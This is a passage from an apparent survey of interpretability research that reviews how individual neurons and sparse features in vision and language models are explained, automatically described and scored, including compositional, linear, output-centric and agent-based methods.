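Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found similar shifts in language models. They recorded activations in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on news articles in four categories. One unit activated moderately on articles about processors and computer chips. It activated most strongly on articles that mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet, and most weakly on articles closer to sport and world news.

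To test whether these ranges affect the model's output, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one category at a time. In one version they set the 30% of units most active for that category to zero on every input. In the other they set a unit to zero only when its activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the category. Both versions lowered accuracy on the target category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points in the first version and 48 in the second. Some of that advantage comes from zeroing fewer activations, and a loss of 48 points means the ranges overlap a great deal. In GPT-2, the losses on other categories were smaller, at 16 and 6 points. The ranges were easiest to tell apart in later layers and in the units most active for a category.

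### Explanations for more of the range

Researchers were already writing richer explanations before they had these measurements. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, used photographs in which people had outlined and named every object. It explained each unit with the single concept whose outlines had the highest IoU with the unit's strongest activations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula. Its search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats.

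For a classifier of places, average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring". A longer formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, raised the unit's IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Other formulas only looked mixed. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

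A search that keeps only ten formulas at each step can discard the beginning of the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. But Mu and Andreas fitted their formulas only to the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, and a better search does not by itself widen that range.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to all activations above zero. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's activations into five bands and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each band. One unit responded to streets in every band, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another unit's formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks in different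 bands. They counted a unit as polysemantic if its bands had unrelated labels. By this measure about 85% of units were polysemantic, up from the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the highest activations. They warned that whether labels are unrelated is a subjective judgement. More bands also give more chances to find an unrelated label.

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with up to 15 concepts are hard to understand. They instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a *linear explanation*. The previous section's example had a unit with activation 10 on huskies and 1 on other dogs. The explanation "9 × husky + 1 × dog" predicts both numbers, because a husky counts as a husky and as a dog. The method finds such a sum as follows:

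1. Collect several thousand candidate concepts, and estimate the probability $P_{ij}$ that concept $i$ is present in image $j$. The estimates come from existing labels or from SigLIP, adjusted so that its outputs match known labels.
2. Find a weight $w_i$ for each concept that makes the weighted sums close to the unit's activations $q_j$ on 70% of the images, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

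$$\min_w \; \sum_j \Big(\sum_i w_i P_{ij} - q_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\Big(0.99\sum_i |w_i| + 0.005\sum_i w_i^2\Big)$$

3. This usually leaves too many concepts to read, so build a shorter list greedily. Try the ten unused concepts with the largest weights, refit the sum with each one added, and keep the one that gives the highest correlation on another 10% of the images.
4. Stop when no concept raises the correlation by more than 0.02, or when the list has ten concepts.

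The remaining 20% of images are the test set. Because step 2 uses all activation levels, a concept that matters only in the middle of the range can enter the explanation. Explanations in the last block of ResNet-50 averaged between four and five concepts. Keeping the five largest weights from step 2 gave nearly the same correlation, so the greedy search is mainly useful for giving simple units short explanations and complicated units longer ones.

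Neither logical formulas nor weighted sums can describe every activation pattern. If a unit activates only on dogs in snow, the formula "dog AND snow" is exact, but a weighted sum predicts some activation for a dog on grass. A formula gives only yes or no, so it can't rank huskies above other dogs. Writing a separate formula for each band of activation strength restores the ranking but multiplies the number of formulas.

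The linear explanations for the last block of ResNet-50 had an average correlation score of 0.38, about twice that of the best single label, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation in a unit's activations. The average was between 0.22 and 0.27 in earlier blocks, where the method's use of whole images is a handicap. Oikarinen and Weng think better concepts and better estimates of $P$ are possible, but they believe much of the shortfall exists because many units have no simple explanation. This counts against the first premise of the argument for scaling.

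### One unit, several collections of text

An explanation can also fail when the probing dataset changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of Google's language model BERT, using one activation per unit for each sentence. They looked up the ten sentences that activated a unit most in each of four collections. For unit 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In one set of passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

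Unit 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 top-activating sets and in 4 of 29 random sets. But a unit's pattern changed depending on which collection the sentences came from, and each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted sentences along random directions in BERT's internal state, and both annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 resulting sets. A convincing pattern among a unit's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the unit itself represented anything.

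They traced the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal state, so different kinds of sentence lie furthest out along any given direction. Within a region, sentences on the same topic lie close together, so the furthest ones often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from about one for every two sets to more than three.

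Dependence on the dataset is a separate problem from dependence on activation strength. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to different things at different strengths within a single dataset, whereas the BERT experiment compares the top ten sentences across datasets. The two problems can be confused because an activation that ranks at the top of one dataset may rank in the middle of another. In the BERT experiment, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher activations than any of the ten from the other. Pooling the two datasets would have turned some of the apparent dependence on the dataset into a dependence on strength.

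Another of their experiments helps separate the two because it covers the whole range of activations. They divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. It did so for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs in a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. Chance would produce far fewer pairs that hold in all four, so some relationships do hold generally. But most held only in some collections, even with the weak activations included.

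The finding that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as single units may not apply to every kind of unit. Oikarinen and Weng point out that in a transformer, the network design behind BERT and most current language models, single units of the running state passed between layers have no special status over other directions. Neurons inside the feed-forward layers do, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In the last block of a vision transformer, linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.15 for units of the running state and 0.35 for feed-forward neurons. The BERT result came from units of the running state in the final layer, where random directions could more easily look as meaningful as units.

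Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing explanations on several datasets, which applies to any unit. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text corpus even affects which sparse features can be scored, since some activate too rarely in a given corpus.

### Are weak activations noise?

A common reply is that weak activations are noise and explanations should ignore them. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) acknowledges that extreme examples may not be typical of a feature, but still labels each feature from its ten strongest examples, partly to avoid noise from weak activations. If this reply is right, a label that fits the strong activations could be enough for understanding the network, even though it predicts activations poorly across the dataset.

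Superposition is one reason to take it seriously. Superposition produces false readings, like those between neighbours in the pentagon, and an explanation written to cover them would describe interference.

La Rosa and colleagues found support for this in the lowest of their five bands. In a layer that sets negative numbers to zero, 93% of units had an uninformative label in that band, such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37% in the second band and 1% or less in the higher bands. The same uninformative labels appeared in all bands of untrained networks. The labels in the middle of the range therefore did not look like noise. Sparse features can also change gradually. One in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) activates most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general.

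In a layer that allows negative numbers, the uninformative labels clustered around zero, while labels at both extremes were usually specific. "Weak" should therefore mean close to zero, not low. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a language-model unit with its highest values on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and its most negative on "is" and "are". But negative values with a specific label may have little effect on the rest of the network. This unit averages −2 and falls to about −7 on "is". The network then applies a function called GELU, which turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into almost exactly zero, so hardly any of the difference reaches later layers.

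Interventions give conflicting evidence about which activations matter. La Rosa and colleagues set the activations in one band at a time to zero. This changed 9.7% of the network's predictions for the lowest band and between 11.6% and 13.8% for the others, so even the band with uninformative labels had an effect. Yet removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as removing a whole band, which suggests that each strong activation matters far more. These experiments and Top Impact share a weakness because they replace activations with zero and count changes of any kind.

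Removing a feature can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the feature's content. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single dominant component in a model's internal state can account for the effect of removing a sparse feature. The features with the largest effects often helped to reconstruct this component, and they differed when the SAE was retrained from another random start.

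Oikarinen and Weng's *ablation score* avoids the problem of the constant. It replaces a unit's activations with those an explanation predicts, then compares the resulting change in loss with the change from replacing them all with the unit's average. The average scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. For the imaginary dog unit with a constant 0.5, the label "dogs" would score 1 after rescaling. On real units in the last block of ResNet-50, labels based on the strongest activations scored about 0.02 at most, and linear explanations scored 0.07. Either those labels are poor even for strong activations, or weaker activations carry much of the useful variation. The score doesn't show which is true, because it combines all activation levels.

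Researchers could help test whether a unit's weak activations matter by shuffling them among the inputs that produced them and leaving the strong ones alone. This keeps the sizes of the weak activations but destroys any connection with content. If accuracy on new inputs stays the same, the network does not rely on that connection, and the weak activations are effectively noise. If accuracy falls, they carry information that an explanation should cover. The test has to be run on many units at once as well as on single ones, because a loss too small to detect in one unit could be large across thousands.

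The other is to score an explanation separately at each level of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar. It groups documents by how strongly they activate a sparse feature, and puts those that don't activate it in a separate group. A language model is given examples from all the groups, writes a description of at most 20 words, and then uses it to predict the group of each of 50 documents. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true order of the groups, so confusing weak with moderate activations lowers it even if every strong activation is predicted correctly. Weak activations could be predictable without being important, since anyone who knows which other features are present can also predict interference. But if shuffling weak activations lowers accuracy and no short description predicts them, the first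 premise fails for that unit. Oikarinen and Weng cite experiments in which people also found a larger part of the range hard to understand.

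## Automatic explanations of language model features

The argument's second and third premises are that a machine can find a unit's description and that a machine can check it. In May 2023, OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 for both tasks, and most later methods for language models are variations on OpenAI's procedure.

### From excerpts to a score

One neuron in GPT-2 XL has the explanation "days of the week". Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure behind such explanations. For this neuron it works as follows:

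1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token (a word or a fragment of one). Keep the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations.
2. Give GPT-4, as the explainer, excerpts from this group as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short phrase, here "days of the week".
3. Give the phrase to GPT-4 again, this time as the scorer and without the activations. GPT-4 now *simulates* the neuron by predicting an activation for each token of a text. For "Wednesday" in "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", it might put a probability of 60% on 9 and 40% on 8, which gives a prediction of 8.6.
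4. Compute the correlation between predicted and recorded activations over all the tokens in ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random.

OpenAI also used an ablation score like the one Oikarinen and Weng later applied to image classifiers. This score takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but these were well under 1% of the total, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, so the method did worst where researchers most needed it. Scores rose when GPT-4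 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

### The highest-rated explanations on new sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found about 1,700 GPT-4 explanations in OpenAI's data that scored at least 0.8, and tested 300 of them. It measured precision on sentences written to fit each explanation and recall on corpus text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64, meaning that neurons failed to activate on more than a third of the sentences that fit their explanations. Average recall was 0.50, and the F1 score was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons.

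The "days of the week" explanation had both kinds of error. The neuron activated on the sentence about a Wednesday music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which names no day. Another neuron, explained as "color-related words", activated on a violet and pink sky but not on magenta flowers, and it also activated in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

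Part of the low recall may come from weak activations. The test counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. Weak activations cannot explain the low precision, because the false positives were cases where the neuron had no positive activation. Among the 300 explanations, those that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because all the GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a real relationship.

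Some explanations were too vague to be clearly right or wrong. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. The paper suggests that explanations might be better written in a programming language, which would remove the ambiguity but mean fewer people could read them.

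The paper also tested whether neurons with a given label affect the network's output in the way the label implies. For example, if some neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers used similar tasks, such as converting units and naming capitals, for numbers, verbs, times and places. These categories covered 27% of all the explanations.

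Copying the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with a concept worked about as well as copying random neurons, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Copying neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best produced 80% of the effect. Some neurons therefore had the right effects, but GPT-4's explanations did not identify them. OpenAI had warned that its explanations covered only a neuron's inputs and not its effects.

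### Cheaper scoring for sparse features

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Sparse autoencoders made this a bigger problem because a single one can have more features than GPT-2 XL has neurons. EleutherAI replaced simulation with two tasks that need only yes-or-no answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as both explainer and scorer. The explainer writes each explanation from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked.

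In *detection*, the scorer receives the explanation and five excerpts, and predicts whether each excerpt activates the feature. If the explanation is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer should answer yes for a line about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marks are correct. Some excerpts have marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and others have marks on random tokens. For example, if "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about offensive line coaches, the correct answer is no, even though the sentence mentions a football position.

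The table compares the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, at 2024 prices. Simulation is cheaper when the scorer predicts all the activations in one pass, but this requires token probabilities that the leading commercial models did not provide.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
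| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation in one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Using Llama to check explanations of a million features by both detection and fuzzing would cost about $12,600, more than 60 times the roughly $200 it would cost to write them.

The two tasks test different things. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the explanation was about linking verbs, often in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as correct, but it could not tell which sentences activated the feature, because such verbs are common and the explanation did not identify the right context. The paper therefore recommends using both scores.

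On a test set of more than 500 features, Llama's explanations had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. Human explanations of 100 features had almost the same medians, at 0.75 and 0.74. On simulation, which takes more compute and requires predicting an activation at every token, the human explanations scored 0.36 and Llama's scored 0.29.

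### Which examples the explainer reads

OpenAI gave its explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* compared this with sampling activating excerpts at random and with taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. It tested all the explanations on excerpts from the whole range.

| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
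|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

These differences are small overall, but they can be large for single features. When the explainer was given the strongest activations of one feature, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the second explanation.

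For another feature, the wider sample made the explanation worse. The explainer produced "descriptions of food or events where food is involved" from the strongest activations, with a detection score of 0.89. Random excerpts included weaker examples that obscured the pattern, so the explainer produced a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

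Explanations based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out text that does not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weakly activating text. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but showing it 60 gave 0.75. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. Van der Ben and colleagues concluded in 2026 that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores.

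### Every neuron in a Llama model

No single way of choosing examples works best for every feature, so one solution is to write several explanations and keep the one with the highest score. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They kept OpenAI's simulation score but computed it with much less compute. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model as the simulator, to predict activations directly, and GPT-4o mini as the explainer, to write descriptions like those that had scored best. For each neuron, the explainer wrote 25 candidates, and the simulator scored them on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones.

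One neuron shows why several attempts help. Its top excerpts included capitalised legal text, a Russian sentence and an Italian one about dark matter. Four of the five candidate explanations shown for it, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86, so a single attempt would probably have missed the pattern.

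The explainer cost $15,951 and the simulator $5,174, a total of $21,125, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Choi and colleagues described the two directions separately, so each description cost about 2.3 cents. The person who wrote descriptions for comparison took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person would need more than 27 years of full-time work to describe both directions of every neuron.

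The human descriptions came from one of the authors, chosen because their descriptions had scored higher than those of three other experts. Across 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automatic ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. The gap narrowed, with averages of 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automatic method also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human averaged three.

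A year earlier, OpenAI had found that people were better than GPT-4 at describing neurons, so this result suggests progress in finding descriptions that score well. It doesn't show that the descriptions cover everything that activates the neurons, because most of the test excerpts were ones that activated them most strongly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found neurons labeled "bible" that activated on text unrelated to the Bible.

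### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features have no clear pattern in their inputs, and writing more candidate explanations doesn't help. EleutherAI found one in the small language model Pythia that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks. Llama could find nothing they had in common. But the feature makes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely, so "promotes female pronouns" is a good description.

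Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the model's output. *Vocabulary projection* takes the model's last step, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. The explainer then describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. *Token change* amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a large corpus for text that activates the feature.

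The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. The description passed if another language model could match it to the correct set of text out of the three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

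Across more than 12,000 features and neurons from four models, descriptions based on the strongest activations did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the share of features whose descriptions passed was 6 to 10 percentage points higher with the combination than with the best single method. One exception was the input test on Llama neurons, where the Transluce descriptions did best.

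Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of what combining input and output descriptions adds. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 sparse features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of features, the output description was more general for 23%, and the two described different aspects of the feature for another 23%. They had no clear relation for the remaining 13%.

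A description passes the input test even if its sentences activate the feature only slightly more than neutral sentences do, so a very broad description can pass. The gains show that output descriptions supply missing information, but not that the combined descriptions are precise.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which do not activate on any text in a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write sentences from these descriptions, and also randomly combined tokens that the features promote or suppress. At least one of these inputs activated 62% of dead features in SAEs trained on the state passed between layers, but only 9% in SAEs trained on feed-forward layers. Most of the revived features activated on a single token directly after the marker that opens a text, and a written sentence activated only 12% of them. This shows that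 the features can activate, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to the described concept in ordinary text.

### Several descriptions, and several ways to fail

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated kinds of text, are another problem for one-line explanations. An explainer given a mixture of these texts may describe only one kind or give a vague description that covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* clusters the activating texts by meaning and describes each cluster separately, and it reported more accurate descriptions than methods that write only one per unit. But readers then have several descriptions to remember for each unit.

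It also helps to know why a description fails, because a unit that responds to unrelated things needs a different remedy from a badly worded description. In 2025, Puri and colleagues introduced FADE, a set of four measures that separate such causes. The "days of the week" neuron can serve as an example:

- *Clarity* is high if sentences generated from the description activate the neuron more than ordinary text does. Sentences about Thursdays would lower it.
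- *Responsiveness* is high if real texts that mention days activate the neuron more than real texts that do not.
- *Purity* is high if the neuron's strong activations occur only on texts about days. Strong activations on sentences like the one about Philadelphia would lower it.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the neuron's activation makes the model write more about days.

FADE's scores can show what kind of improvement to try, though FADE doesn't write the better description itself. If clarity is low and purity is high, a narrower description may help, since the unit may respond to only some of what the description covers, such as certain days. If purity is low, the unit may need a second description. Low faithfulness is a reason to look at the unit's effects on the output.

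### Agents that test their own explanations

All the methods so far choose the evidence before the explainer writes anything. A researcher would probably form a hypothesis, write sentences to test it, and revise it when the unit responds unexpectedly. Agents, which are programs built on language models, can now do the same. *SAGE* keeps several explanations for each sparse feature and refines them over repeated rounds of testing. The testing addresses the problem of unchecked first guesses, and keeping several explanations addresses polysemantic features.

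Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that starts with an ordinary one-line explanation of a feature. The agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and scores the explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It then revises the explanation where the scores are weakest. If two explanations with different meanings score about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

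For one feature in Gemma 2, the original explanation was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions correctly described the text as informal French. For another feature, the agent ended with two competing explanations, one about code and equations and one about medical research.

The overall results don't establish whether revising explanations improves them. After up to four revisions, one of the revised explanations ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. GPT-4o mini's 64% is well below that, and Claude's 83% comes from only 60 features. An improvement is still possible, because the chance level is lower for features where the agent stopped before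 making four revisions.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also had the agent write new test sentences for each explanation. Like other generated inputs, these sentences can favour narrow explanations. A better comparison would be to choose the agent's final explanation first, then test it and the original explanation on the same natural texts.

### Explanations without example texts

Another approach published in 2026 does away with example texts when it writes an explanation. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to describe a sparse feature from its direction alone. They insert the direction into the model's internal state while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

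$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at one token, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the internal state over the tokens where the direction is inserted, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the insertion. The layers after the insertion learn to turn the altered state into a description, using up to 48,000 existing explanations from Neuronpedia as examples.

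The method avoids searching a large corpus again for every new SAE. Once trained, the model needs only a short prompt for each feature, and it can describe features from SAEs it was not trained on. With an extra conversion step, it can also describe features from other language models.

The best version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Neuronpedia's explanation for 52% to 56% of features in two samples of 1,000. In a sample of 200 features prioritized in the SAE's training, agreement reached 80.5%. The model had not seen any of these features in training, so it had learned something general about how directions relate to meanings. Agreement rose with model size. With 12,000 training examples and a layer about a quarter of the way through each network, agreement on the first sample of 1,000 was 20% with 1 billion parameters, 33% with 4 billion and 48% with 27 billion. Agreement was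 lower in later layers.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can agree with Neuronpedia's without being accurate. Neuronpedia's explanations came from each feature's strongest activations. A model that learns to reproduce them may also reproduce their mistakes, and a better description of a feature could count as a disagreement. The test also left out the features that most need better explanations, those whose examples had no coherent pattern or whose existing explanations were vague.

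Other work combines features instead of improving the explanation of each one. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used sparse features to study how the behaviour of language-model agents changed during training. It turned feature explanations into hypotheses, such as that the agents increasingly adopted an imperial persona with royal titles, and tested whether each one distinguished early from late training. Of the 20 hypotheses based on single features, 9 were statistically significant, compared with 26 of the 29 based on descriptions of groups of features with related meanings. Explanations that are unreliable individually can therefore still be useful together, although a significant difference between early and late training does not show that a description covers everything that activates the features in its group.

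## Automatic explanations of visual features, checked by human raters

Researchers began automating explanations of image classifiers several years before OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons. A method for vision has to select images and put what they show into words. Most methods have focused on the images that activate a unit most, and until recently the people rating the explanations also focused on those images.

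### From pictures to words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each unit with a dataset called Broden, whose photographs have labels for more than 1,000 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photographs and find the cut-off that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every photograph.
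2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and mark the area above the cut-off.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU between the marked areas and the labelled areas across the dataset.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

That final threshold is low. If the two areas were the same size, an IoU of 0.04 would mean that less than 8% of each area overlapped the other. The method also can't name anything that Broden lacks. For one unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines", it chose "crosswalk".

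Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. They showed people the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. After collecting three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven vision models, they trained a captioning system called MILAN on them. For a new unit, MILAN looks at the top 15 images, $E$, and picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

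$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these images with $d$, and the second how likely a person is to use $d$ for units in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 10% for these images and 5% in general, while "grass near animals" has 6% and 0.1%. The scores are −1.70 and −1.43, so the more specific description scores higher although it is less likely for these images. MILAN still gave vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns" for some units. It also described brass instruments as noodle dishes, presumably because noodle dishes were closer to something in its training data.

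Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed neither labelled pixels nor human descriptions. They used CLIP to measure how well every image in the probing dataset matches each of 20,000 common English words, then chose the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations. Their measure of fit for a word $t$ is

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + p(x \in B)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

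where $p(x \in B)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs among the unit's top images, $p(t \mid x)$ comes from CLIP, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for words that are likely anyway. An image with no chance of belonging to the top group adds log 1, which is zero. The method therefore reads activations for the whole dataset but gives almost all the weight to the strongest. It is very fast, and labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. On output units of a place classifier, it picked the exact class name for 58% of units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the same list of concepts.

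Single words are often too imprecise to describe units in the middle of a network. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, uses three existing models to write longer descriptions. An image-to-text model captions the unit's top images, including close-up crops of the active regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes five candidate descriptions of what most of the captions share. Finally, an image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate, and DnD selects a candidate based on how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original top images. In a test with raters, this last step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. For one unit, it changed the description from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings".

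Unlike DnD, which follows the same steps for every unit, MAIA chooses what to try next. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced this agent in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. It is a vision-language model that can look up a unit's exemplars, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure how the unit responds. If all the exemplars showed dogs on grass, for example, it could replace the grass with sand and see whether the activation fell. A dataset of photographs would rarely contain such a matched pair. MAIA originally ran on GPT-4 with vision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted its tools for newer models and let the agent reuse results from earlier experiments, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label sparse features.

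| Method | Images it looks at | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | All labelled photographs, with activations split at the top 0.5% | Concepts labelled in Broden |
| MILAN | The 15 with the strongest activations | A captioner trained on human descriptions |
| CLIP-Dissect | The whole probing dataset, weighted heavily towards the strongest activations | A list of words, which the user can change |
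| DnD | The strongest activations and crops of them, then generated images | Captions summarised by a language model |
| MAIA | Exemplars, then images it generates or edits | A vision-language model |

### Ratings based on the top images

Each new method seemed to improve on the last in human ratings. Bai and colleagues showed raters the ten images that most activated a unit, along with descriptions from four methods, and collected 3,000 evaluations. On ResNet-50, DnD's descriptions averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. Raters chose DnD's description as the best 51% of the time.

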